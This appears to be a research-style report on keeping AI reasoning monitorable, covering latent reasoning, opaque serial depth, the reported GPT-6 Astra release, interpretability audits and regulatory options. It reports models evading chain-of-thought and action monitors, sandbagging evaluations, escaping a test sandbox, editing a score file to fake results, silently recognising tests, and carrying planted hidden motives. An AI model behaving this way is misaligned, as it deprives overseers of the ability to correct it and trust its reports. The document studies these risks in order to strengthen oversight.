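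A model can rely on something without writing it down. If a user adds "I think the answer is 1020" to a maths question, a model may change its answer to 1020 without mentioning the hint. OpenAI found very low monitorability on one test of whether models reason openly about pleasing the user. In a 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, accept that monitoring the chain of thought will miss some misbehaviour. They recommend using it alongside other safety methods. Because monitorability may be fragile, they also ask developers to consider how each design decision affects it.

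### Two ways to reason without words

The usual process discards a lot of information. After the last layer, the model holds a long list of numbers, its hidden state. The program reduces these numbers to a single token and starts the next pass from that. Suppose the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens and the hidden state consists of 8,000 numbers of 16 bits each:

one token: log₂(200,000) ≈ 18 bits

one hidden state: 8,000 × 16 = 128,000 bits

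With latent reasoning, the program feeds the model's hidden state straight back in as the next input instead of converting it into words. After a set number of rounds, the model returns to writing words and gives its answer. The hidden state can hold more information than a single word, and although the model won't use all of that capacity, it can carry more forward at each step and so needs fewer steps. A human reader sees only the question and the answer.

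Recurrent depth is a smaller change. Before producing each token, the model runs the hidden state through the same layers again, which is why engineers also call it a looped transformer. In a 60-layer model that runs twice, the output of layer 60 goes back to layer 1, and the model produces a token only after the second pass. This gives the developer as many sequential steps as a 120-layer model while storing the weights of only 60 layers. A developer can also loop only some of the layers. The model still writes its chain of thought in words, but it can do more unseen computation before each one.

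### Counting the steps that nobody can read

Opaque serial depth is the longest run of sequential computation a model can perform without passing through readable text. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah defined it in a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind. Layers can stand in for steps in a simple illustration:

| Design | Calculation | Opaque steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 100 layers, a word after each pass | 100 × 1 | 100 |
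| The same layers run twice before each word | 100 × 2 | 200 |
| Hidden state fed back for 1,000 passes | 100 × 1,000 | 100,000 |

A model in the top row can write for hours without raising its count, because the count restarts with each word. Agents that message each other in ordinary text don't raise it either.

Layers are only a rough unit, since engineers may disagree about what counts as a layer in a new design. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, instead counts elementary operations on pairs of numbers. For a standard transformer, its measure comes to roughly:

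depth = layers × (4 × log₂ h + log₂ n + 17)

Here h is the length of the hidden state, n is the length of the text in tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up to whole numbers. The logarithms appear because a computer can add up a list in pairs, halving its length each round. With 100 layers, a hidden state of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Running the layers twice gives 17,200, and feeding the state back 1,000 times gives 8.6 million. By Redwood's count, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, and Redwood would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that.

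The measure also needs a test of what counts as readable. Redwood lets text restart the count only if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand. The developer also must not have added new symbols or trained the model to use words as a code for its internal states. Otherwise, a company could turn hidden states into strings of meaningless words and claim a low depth.

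A developer can calculate this figure before training starts, which isn't possible with a behavioural test. But the definition excludes ordinary later training by design, even if that training makes the chain of thought illegible. A low figure therefore shows that the model must write out long reasoning, but not that anyone will understand what it writes. Redwood also admits a flaw in the definition, which gives the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high figure because of long sequences of trivial calculations.

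### Calculating the monitorability tax

OpenAI's "monitorability tax" is easiest to calculate by comparing two setups that are equally capable:

tax = (computing cost of the more monitorable setup − cost of the cheaper setup) ÷ cost of the cheaper setup

Suppose the company can run its coding agent on a model with 400 billion weights that writes 2,000 tokens per task, or on one with 100 billion weights that writes 12,000. Both complete 70% of the company's tasks, and the smaller model is easier to monitor because it writes more of its reasoning down. Computing cost is roughly proportional to weights multiplied by tokens:

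large model: 400 billion × 2,000 = 800 trillion

small model: 100 billion × 12,000 = 1,200 trillion

tax: (1,200 − 800) ÷ 800 = 50%

If the large model costs £10,000 a month to run, the company pays £5,000 more for the small, monitorable one. The extra cost is worthwhile if better monitoring prevents at least one serious incident costing £200,000 every 40 months. The small model might also take longer, needing two minutes at 100 tokens a second where the large model finishes in 40 seconds at 50.

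In its December 2025 study, OpenAI trained a family of models with amounts of computing power that differed up to a hundredfold in pretraining, the initial phase of learning from text. It then gave them all the same reinforcement learning on maths, science and coding tasks, and ran each one at many levels of reasoning effort. OpenAI found that a smaller model could replace a larger one by reasoning at length. Choosing the smaller model gives up some capability compared with using the extra computing power to let the larger model reason for longer, a loss OpenAI described as small next to the gain in monitorability.

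The size of the tax depends on which two models a developer compares and how long each one reasons, so these results don't give a single rate. OpenAI also trained each model only once, and one medium-sized model didn't fit the trend. The capability tests were close to the tasks the models had trained on, so a company with an unusual codebase would have to measure its own tax.

The published comparisons don't yet allow the same calculation for latent reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) cites several studies in which latent reasoning greatly reduced the number of reasoning steps, but its own experiments measure accuracy, not computing power. They compare versions of a small language model with about a billion weights. On school maths problems, the version that wrote its reasoning down got 61.9% right, two latent versions got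 55.5% and 56.1%, and a version that answered immediately got 25.5%. The latent versions kept more than four-fifths of the benefit of reasoning, in fewer steps, but the formula requires equally capable models, and these were not. On common-sense questions, the version that answered immediately did best, with 68.3%, and the one that wrote its reasoning down did worst, with 62.9%, so for tasks like those, written reasoning uses more computing power and lowers accuracy.

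### The GPT-6 Astra episode

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, citing an anonymous source familiar with the model's development. OpenAI had a plausible commercial motive, since many businesses were complaining about the price of frontier models and, as Hashim explains, a looped model gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper network.

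The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said the company had apparently violated "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Wildeford called the design "potentially reckless" and noted that OpenAI was also investing heavily in monitoring chains of thought. Several of the experts Kahn cites worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. If OpenAI made the technique normal, competitors might copy and extend it until nobody could read their models' reasoning at all.

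Pachocki replied that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought. He said the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023, but did not deny that Astra used recurrence. He also expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and promised more details.

If GPT-4 had the 100 layers of the illustration above, Pachocki's figure would mean that Astra had at most 200 opaque steps in a row, not the 100,000 in the most alarming version of the story. Astra would still need to write down most long reasoning. Doubling the depth is not trivial, though, because the depth of open models has grown so slowly that, by Redwood Research's estimate, looping the layers twice adds as much depth as years of ordinary scaling. Pachocki also compared Astra with GPT-4 and not with its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so his figure doesn't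 show how much the depth had just changed. He didn't say how much computing power the change saved, so outsiders couldn't work out what OpenAI had gained in return.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and reported that it was less monitorable than Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was less likely to write anything incriminating in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it wrote. The system card, as quoted by The Stack, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

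*Astra is hard to monitor*, a long critique of the release, quotes the system card's figures on how often models succeed when instructed to shape their written reasoning in a particular way. For texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. As recently as March, OpenAI described models' poor control over their chains of thought as good news, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either.

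Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI's testers told it to. It could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it got past OpenAI's internal monitors on some sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and concluded that the risk may be largely limited to harmful tasks that need little reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes this conclusion, arguing that a model could write down the innocent parts of a harmful task and keep the rest out of the text. It compares this to someone plotting a revolution, who can usefully keep a notebook of train times, even if the secret police will read it, as long as the plot isn't in there.

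OpenAI had reassuring results too. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that some of OpenAI's evidence for good behaviour comes from reading chains of thought that now reveal less. The lower count could partly reflect misbehaviour that the monitors missed. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should consider the limits of monitoring.

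Monitoring also has a running cost, separate from the tax. OpenAI now monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools, which would include the coding agent, and says this takes significant computing power. The monitoring gives the company running the agent some protection, but the monitors have become less reliable.

### The dispute over the cause

Tomek Korbak, lead author of the 2025 position paper, was working at OpenAI when it released Astra. He wrote that he was "deeply worried by the trend" because monitoring the chain of thought had no good substitute. He blamed the drop on a jump in the model's intelligence, not on its architecture or any training that acted directly on the chain of thought.

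*Astra is hard to monitor* attributes much of the decline to greater capability, but considers the drop too large for that to be the only cause. It suggests other contributors, including the looped layers and the growing number of descriptions of AI monitoring in training text. Redwood Research says the cause is unclear, but finds the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

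Outsiders would need to know more about how OpenAI built Astra to tell whether a mistake by the company made it hard to monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that a mistake would be better news, because a developer can undo a design choice. If Korbak is right, every more capable model will be harder to monitor, whether or not it uses loops.

One way to test the two explanations is to ask how much models can do without writing anything. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this by human working time. It looks for tasks that a model completes half the time with no written reasoning, and asks how long people typically need for them. For GPT-5.5, the answer was about three minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every year since 2019. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, then estimated 30 minutes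 for Astra on maths problems. At one doubling a year, that increase should have taken:

log₂(30 ÷ 3) = log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 years

Astra came out in the same year as GPT-5.5. AISI warned that its estimate might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a different and wider set of tasks and estimated 15 to 40 minutes, with a possible range of 8 minutes to an hour. Even 15 minutes would be more than two years ahead of the trend. The improvement was especially clear on tasks that require many steps in a row, as one would expect from a deeper model, though a more intelligent model might also do better on them. The result is therefore evidence that the steady trend alone doesn't explain Astra's performance, but it doesn't show that the loops were responsible.

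### What makes reasoning harder to monitor

OpenAI examined the causes more systematically in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), by Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues, including Pachocki. The researchers tracked two warning signs rather than monitorability itself: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what it writes in one.

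Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, and developers measure its success by perplexity, which falls as predictions improve. A model that on average gives the correct token a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity could do more without written reasoning, and that some architectural changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could improve a model's control over its chain of thought.

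Wang and colleagues acknowledge that both signs are imperfect, because a model that can solve a problem silently or disguise its reasoning won't necessarily do so. But they conclude that the two signs together indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

The perplexity finding is the most troubling because the whole aim of pretraining is to reduce perplexity. A developer can leave out a loop and lose some efficiency, but keeping perplexity high means building a worse model. draganover (2026) collects further evidence of this relationship in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and points out that architectural changes can add to the effect. On this evidence, both sides of the Astra dispute may be partly right.

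OpenAI's findings about reinforcement learning have been less consistent, which suggests that measurements from one generation of models are a poor guide to the next. In December 2025, it reported that two large training runs hadn't materially reduced monitorability, though it warned that much larger ones might. In March 2026, it found that models' control over their chains of thought declined with further training. By November, it was listing reinforcement learning among the things that can increase that control.

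AISI tests models from several developers before their release and has seen similar changes in them. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), published on 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated in May. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) summarises the figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any working, Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models managed only problems that would take up to about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to do so over texts of tens of thousands of words. AISI's tests don't show how often models leave content out in ordinary use without being told to.

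Another AISI experiment used a monitor that had access only to a model's actions. Testers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards refused in 64% of runs. In the remaining runs, with the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed at least three times as often as earlier models. The monitor still caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions.

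This result makes readable reasoning more valuable, because it weakens the argument that a company can just monitor the agent's actions instead. However, *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that in OpenAI's tests, action monitors work better on Astra than on earlier models. AISI thinks monitoring remains useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

### Written and latent reasoning compared directly

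In August 2026, Ferreira and colleagues tested whether a model without readable reasoning is much harder to monitor, which is the assumption behind most of the alarm about latent reasoning. They found that the assumption held only in part.

Ferreira and colleagues gave their small models questions with and without a hint containing the correct answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was present, they counted it as relying on the hint. The original models differed greatly in how often they did this, so the researchers first trained them all to use hints. Monitors then had to detect this reliance from a single run, without seeing the run that had no hint.

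On maths problems, a monitor that read the written reasoning did well because the model's answer contradicted its last written calculation 79% of the time when it had relied on a hint, compared with 4% when it hadn't. For example, the model might calculate 60 and then answer 1020. On common-sense questions, the written reasoning was little help, because a model can find plausible support for almost any answer. When Ferreira and colleagues artificially created a mismatch by replacing the reasoning in the hint-following cases with reasoning from unrelated questions, the monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

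The researchers tried translating the latent models' hidden states back into words. On maths, a monitor trained on one such translation did about as well as a monitor reading real written reasoning. On common-sense questions, the translations were mostly unreadable. For most tasks and models, the best monitor read the model's internal numbers directly, though this technique has its own drawbacks. Overall, the type of task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the model reasoned in words.

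These findings weaken the claim that latent reasoning always makes monitoring impossible, but they are limited evidence about frontier models. The models tested were tiny, their reasoning was short, and they had been deliberately trained to follow hints. Detecting a copied answer is also easier than detecting a plan. Ferreira and colleagues didn't test recurrent depth, and they leave open whether the signal would survive if training rewarded a model for hiding it. The company running the coding agent has a more immediate problem. It can usually buy access to a frontier model's output but not to its internals, so without readable reasoning it could be left with only the agent's actions to monitor.

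### Training readable reasoning back in

An obvious remedy would be to reward a model when a monitor approves of its chain of thought. The danger is that the model learns to write text that satisfies the monitor and continues to misbehave. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training stage that uses no monitor. It rewards chains of thought that carry information about the model's own output, measured as mutual information:

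information = uncertainty about the output before reading the text − uncertainty after reading it

If an agent's next command is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. If the text then makes the reader 90% sure which it will be, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the text has supplied about 0.53 bits.

Bakker, Anwar and their co-authors tried this training on three models whose chains of thought had become harder to monitor. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had learned to obscure its reasoning after being trained against a monitor, and the third had been trained on artificial documents that had a similar effect. The training made all three easier to monitor. In models with undamaged chains of thought, it also made unsafe responses easier to predict.

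This is the most encouraging result so far, but the researchers used models damaged in known ways, and nobody has established what went wrong in Astra. The reward also treats text as informative even if it doesn't explain the agent's choice. If an agent writes "I will now delete the database" just before doing so, a monitor could use that text to block the command but wouldn't learn why the agent chose it.

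OpenAI is looking for training methods that encourage monitorability without teaching models to hide their reasoning, and is investigating whether it can reverse the increase in control in future models. It says there is "real uncertainty" about whether these efforts will succeed. The potential saving is large, because a developer pays for an extra stage of training once per model, while a company that runs a smaller model for longer pays the monitorability tax on every task.

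## What inspecting a model's internals costs and how reliable it is

If developers can't keep a model's written reasoning readable, they can still look for signs of trouble in the numbers inside the model. A rule could require the developer of a coding agent to do this before release and file the results with a regulator. Methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. The least demanding adds almost none to what running the model already takes, while the one with the most readable output produces about 500 tokens of text for every token it examines.

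### Probes

A probe is a small program that developers train to recognise one thing in a model's hidden states, such as a request for help with an attack. They collect hidden states from one layer for many texts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and fit a weight to each number. The simplest kind of probe takes in a new hidden state h and outputs a probability:

probability of harm = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

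A probe reading a hidden state of 8,000 numbers needs about 8,000 multiplications per token, while a model with 100 billion weights needs about 100 billion. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes classified requests better than separate language models did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending a language model the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain reduced errors further, though the margin of error was wide. Copying the hidden states out of the model also adds little delay. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports no noticeable delay for a single request to a small open model and a 0.067% delay for eight requests at once.

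False alarms are harder to control. The same paper used 100 harmless cases to set a probe's threshold for a false alarm rate of at most 10%. On new cases from the same dataset, the rate was 18.7%. The probe stayed within the limit on two other datasets, and a fourth had too few harmless cases to set a threshold. If the company's coding agent handles 10,000 tasks a day, nearly all of them harmless, a rate of 18.7% means almost 1,900 false alarms daily.

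A probe also detects only what its developers had examples of, so it is more useful for enforcing a rule about a known danger than for finding unknown ones.

### Sparse autoencoders

Developers who don't know what to look for can use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks each hidden state down into a small number of features:

hidden state ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature, a pattern of numbers the autoencoder has learned, and each a is the strength of that feature in this hidden state. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild the hidden state accurately while keeping nearly every a at zero. The output is a short list of active features from a dictionary that may contain millions. A person or another model then has to name each feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest.

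Training the dictionary takes a lot of compute but happens only once, and running it takes little enough that developers might be able to apply it to every token. The weak point is the names given to the dictionary's features. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that a feature can have a sensible name without playing any part in what the model does. They describe a safety team that checks the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that causes deception, and declares the model safer. The team could have missed a feature that contributes to deception but has a harmless-sounding name.

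### Circuit discovery

Circuit discovery looks for the parts of a model that together produce one behaviour. It takes the model, a narrow task and pairs of prompts, and returns a circuit, which is a small part of the network that can perform the task by itself.

For example, a model completes "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave the bag to" with "Mary". An analyst runs the model again with other names, copies the values of one component from the first run into the second, and checks whether "Mary" becomes more likely. If so, that component probably matters. Software repeats this test, or a faster approximation of it, across the whole network and keeps the connections with the largest effects.

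People then have to interpret the result. When Anthropic traced circuits in Claude, they needed a few hours to do this for a prompt of a few dozen words, and the method captured only a fraction of the computation. Some tracing methods also require a cross-layer transcoder, an easier-to-read substitute for part of the network. Training one for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for one hour). Barez and colleagues consider such training intractable for frontier models. That may be too pessimistic, since Anthropic has used a related kind of tracing on Claude Opus 4.6, though only to check particular findings.

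### Natural language autoencoders and the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method whose output anyone can read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two extra copies of the model. One takes in a hidden state and writes a description of it. The other reads only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction:

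score = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the hidden states)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average hidden state, and 1 is perfect. Anthropic's versions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score does not require the description to be true or even readable. The researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries and penalised the writing copy for drifting too far from them, which kept the text in English.

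For Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion weights, the main training stage took a day and a half on 16 chips:

16 chips × 36 hours = 576 GPU-hours

At an assumed £2 per GPU-hour, that is about £1,150, though a frontier model would cost far more. Using the method is the larger problem, because describing every hidden state in a 10,000-token transcript, at 500 tokens per description, produces 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard doing this for much longer transcripts as impractical. Coding agents routinely produce longer ones, so an inspector would have to read only a sample of the hidden states.

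Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker well before the model wrote any Russian, which led researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In another case, testers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on its own answer, and circuit tracing supported this.

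The finding most relevant to regulators is that a model may recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions of a model's internals indicated that it recognised an evaluation on 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, compared with under 1% of the time in ordinary use. In the destructive-actions test, the model never wrote that it was being evaluated. Nobody can check directly whether a model thinks it is being tested, but the measured rate fell or stayed level when researchers made the tests more realistic, as it should if the method works.

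These percentages are imprecise. The researchers read descriptions of 50 random tokens per transcript and counted the transcript if at least one description mentioned a test. In a blackmail scenario, this method detected less test awareness than the model had stated in writing, because the sample often missed the relevant passage. The descriptions also contain made-up details. One description of a passage about Korean history named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across several tokens and confirm them by other means. That is reasonable for an investigator, but a regulator who received only the descriptions could not do the same.

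### Building large models to be readable

A rule could instead require models that need less deciphering. The best-known attempt is OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, experimental models with most of their weights forced to zero. In the sparsest, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) found in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that the circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for closing a Python string with the correct quotation mark, single or double, has 12 parts and 9 connections.

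The researchers understood some circuits well enough to predict mistakes. One model kept track of nested brackets by averaging over all the preceding text, so they expected a long list to dilute the signal and make the model close the wrong number of brackets. The model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the remaining weights could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

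However, sparse models are prohibitively expensive. Gao and colleagues estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar capability. Better software could narrow the gap, but the researchers expect it to remain large because of how sparse networks compute. If the company now pays £10,000 a month to run its coding agent, an equally capable sparse one would cost £1 million to £10 million a month. No such agent exists, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability.

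They see more promise in training a sparse model alongside an existing one, with translators between the two at each layer. A developer could do this for a narrow subject such as deception and use the readable sparse model to study the existing one. So far they have tried it only on a four-layer model and simple coding tasks. Interpreting each circuit took about a day of a researcher's time, even in the sparse models.

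### Two analysts, one model, different conclusions

For today's frontier models, a rule would have to rely on inspecting ordinary networks. Annex IV of the AI Act requires providers to describe a system's "general logic", and a provider might offer a circuit as evidence of it. But that evidence is useful only if a second competent analyst would reach a compatible conclusion. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested this on GPT-2 small, an old and tiny language model, using the task of identifying who received the bag in a sentence.

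Mahale varied seven choices that an analyst has to make:

- the rule for scoring connections
- the way to switch a connection off
- the altered prompts used for comparison
- the measure of success
- the threshold for keeping a connection
- the wording of the prompt
- the random seed, which here selects the sample of prompts

Every option came from published software. Excluding one scoring rule that crashed whenever it ran left 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into the kind of statement a provider might file about whether the behaviour arises mainly in the early, middle or late layers and how widely it is spread.

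Mahale's main measure is the flip rate:

flip rate = pairs of analyses with different statements ÷ all pairs of analyses

The flip rate is the share of pairs of analyses that disagree. If six of ten analysts say "early" and four say "late", 24 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 53%. In the experiment it was 73.2%. The two most common conclusions were that the behaviour was in the early layers (41.1% of the analyses) and that it was in the late layers (28.5%). The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

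An obvious remedy is to standardise the method, so Mahale calculated how much disagreement would remain:

| What the analyses had in common | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing fixed | 73.2% |
| Same random seed | 73.1% |
| Same way of switching connections off | 70.1% |
| Same measure of success | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size, and statements that mention only the layers | 27.1% |

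No single setting solves the problem. Comparing circuits of the same size helped most, but size is a result of the analysis, so a standard can't simply prescribe it along with the other settings. The circuits do contain some information, since their flip rate was 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of the same size.

Mahale offers standards bodies a decision rule. A provider lists every setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a source for each, and publishes the program that turns circuits into statements. It then runs all the combinations. If α is the share of disagreement that the standards body will tolerate, the provider may file the most common statement only if:

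share of analyses that produce it ≥ 1 − α

With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the analyses must agree, so 41.1% agreement falls far short. The provider must also report how many analyses produced no result. One advantage of the rule is that the regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are correct.

However, the rule only tests whether analysts agree, and they can agree on a worthless result. In Mahale's data, random sets of 1,000 or more connections always produce the same statement because they touch every component of the model, so they would pass at any tolerance. A standards body that adopted the rule should therefore also require the real circuits to do better than random ones. It should draw up the list of defensible settings itself, since a provider could leave out those that produce inconvenient results.

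The 73.2% figure would need testing before being applied to other models, because Mahale studied only one small model and one task, and more than half of the surviving analyses used the same measure of success. A planned repeat on a second small model, Pythia-160m, had not been run when the paper appeared in August. Even so, a method that produces contradictory results on a standard exercise is not ready to support a legal filing about a model thousands of times larger.

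### Guidelines that don't exist yet

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting explanations of how small networks had learned a type of abstract arithmetic. A third study found both partly correct, but their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. The three studies took about two years, which is too long for a regulator deciding on a release.

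Lan and colleagues call for guidelines that an auditor could check a study against. For example, researchers should run their method on a randomised model and confirm that the finding disappears, a kind of safeguard that Mahale's rule lacks. They should test on random samples instead of favourable examples, and report failures. If a probe finds a concept in a hidden state, they should alter that state to test whether the model uses the concept. Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop these guidelines on a public platform that also collects replications and negative results, which rarely get their own papers. Biologists have a similar common standard that sets out the minimum a study of gene activity must report.

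A legislator can't simply refer to these guidelines, because they are still a proposal. Lan and colleagues say that nobody should adopt or trust this kind of audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice.

Better access for auditors wouldn't be enough either. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* notes that verifying the absence of a dangerous mechanism is a largely unsolved problem even for models whose weights anyone can download. It is difficult because an inspector examines only part of a model. Barez and colleagues recommend that developers state which part. For instance, a developer should report that it found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of scores, not that the model has no such circuit. The narrower statement is honest, but it gives a regulator little to rely on.

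### Problems that inspection still catches

Supporters of inspection can reply that it doesn't have to prove a model safe to be useful. A method that finds only some problems is still worth using, provided nobody treats a clean result as proof that the model has none.

Anthropic's audits give this reply some support. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presents another tool, the Jacobian lens, which lists words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to say later. In a test from the Opus 4.6 audit, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the score file instead. While the model typed the false figures, the lens showed "manipulation". A monitor that watched the agent's actions could also have seen the edit, which weakens the example, but the lens added evidence that the edit was not an innocent mistake.

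An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more persuasive. The model never attempted blackmail in a scenario designed to elicit it, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the prompt. When researchers suppressed the corresponding patterns and reran the scenario, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. The original test result alone would have misled a regulator, and reading the model's output more carefully wouldn't have helped.

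Anthropic also tested whether an automated auditor could find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had deliberately corrupted. With natural language autoencoders and no access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without natural language autoencoders, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when it had other inspection tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. An auditor that could search the model's initial training data often found the motive almost immediately, so natural language autoencoders are most useful to people who can't see that data. Barez and colleagues cite research in which a different inspection tool gave automated investigators no clear advantage over questioning the model from outside.

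On this evidence, a developer that has these tools should use them. If investigators find a problem by inspection, they can confirm it by other means, as Anthropic did with the faulty training examples. A clean result is much less useful, and it is what developers would usually report in a legal filing before release.

### What would have to improve before a mandate

The most important missing number is how often inspectors find a flaw that is really there. Let p be the chance that a model has a hidden flaw before anyone inspects it, and d the chance that an inspection finds such a flaw. Assuming no false alarms, the chance that a model still has the flaw after a clean inspection is:

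p × (1 − d) ÷ (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 10%. If d is 15%, the best rate any auditor achieved in Anthropic's contest without access to the training data, a clean inspection reduces the risk only to 8.6%. If d were 90%, it would reduce the risk to 1.1%. The contest covered a single model, and auditors had to identify the underlying motive, which is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so d could be higher for a simpler task. It should also be higher for inspectors who can search the training data, since auditors with that access did better in the contest. Regulators could measure d by having independent teams plant many kinds of flaws in realistic models and asking inspectors to find them without telling them which models are affected.

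Inspectors would also have to agree about the same model, and their findings would have to disappear in a randomised version of it. Both conditions can be measured now without a complete understanding of the model.

Cost matters less than reliability for a single inspection before release, because a frontier developer can afford hundreds or thousands of GPU-hours. Cost matters more if a rule requires continuous inspection of an agent's work. Of the methods discussed here, only probes clearly use little enough compute for that. A rule that required probes would have to limit missed cases as well as false alarms, because a probe that never flagged anything would meet a limit on false alarms alone.

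A mandate could also make the methods it depends on less reliable. Barez and colleagues warn that models may learn to hide suspicious activity from a monitor that reads their internals, and that attackers who know which features the monitor checks can write prompts that avoid them. Developers should therefore file any detailed description of the monitor with the regulator confidentially, and they shouldn't train the model to pass the inspection.

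Amodei objected in 2025 that nobody could say what the law should require of companies. A regulator could now write reasonably precise instructions for probes that look for a known danger. For circuits and written descriptions of hidden states, it could ask developers to report which methods they used, how much of the model they covered and what they found, but it has no basis yet for setting a pass mark.

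## Choosing what the rule fixes: the design, the test result or the disclosure

A regulator that can't yet set a pass mark for inspecting a frontier model's internals has other ways to keep the model monitorable. It can forbid designs in which a model does most of its reasoning out of sight, require every model to pass a monitoring test, make developers publish what they know about monitorability, or give agents more freedom only when overseers can follow what they do. If the developer of the coding agent's model is considering a cheaper design with more latent reasoning, the type of rule determines whether the developer has to deal with monitorability before training the model, before using it, or only when reporting on it.

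### Forbidding designs with extensive latent reasoning

A design rule needs a measurable limit, and the best available candidate is opaque serial depth. Suppose the limit is 50,000 unreadable steps in a row by Redwood Research's count. The 100-layer model described earlier performs 8,600 steps each time it runs through its layers:

50,000 ÷ 8,600 ≈ 5.8

The developer could run the layers up to five times before each word, but couldn't feed the hidden state back 1,000 times. By Redwood's estimates, every current frontier model would probably stay within this limit. An auditor with access to the developer's plans could check the figure before training began.

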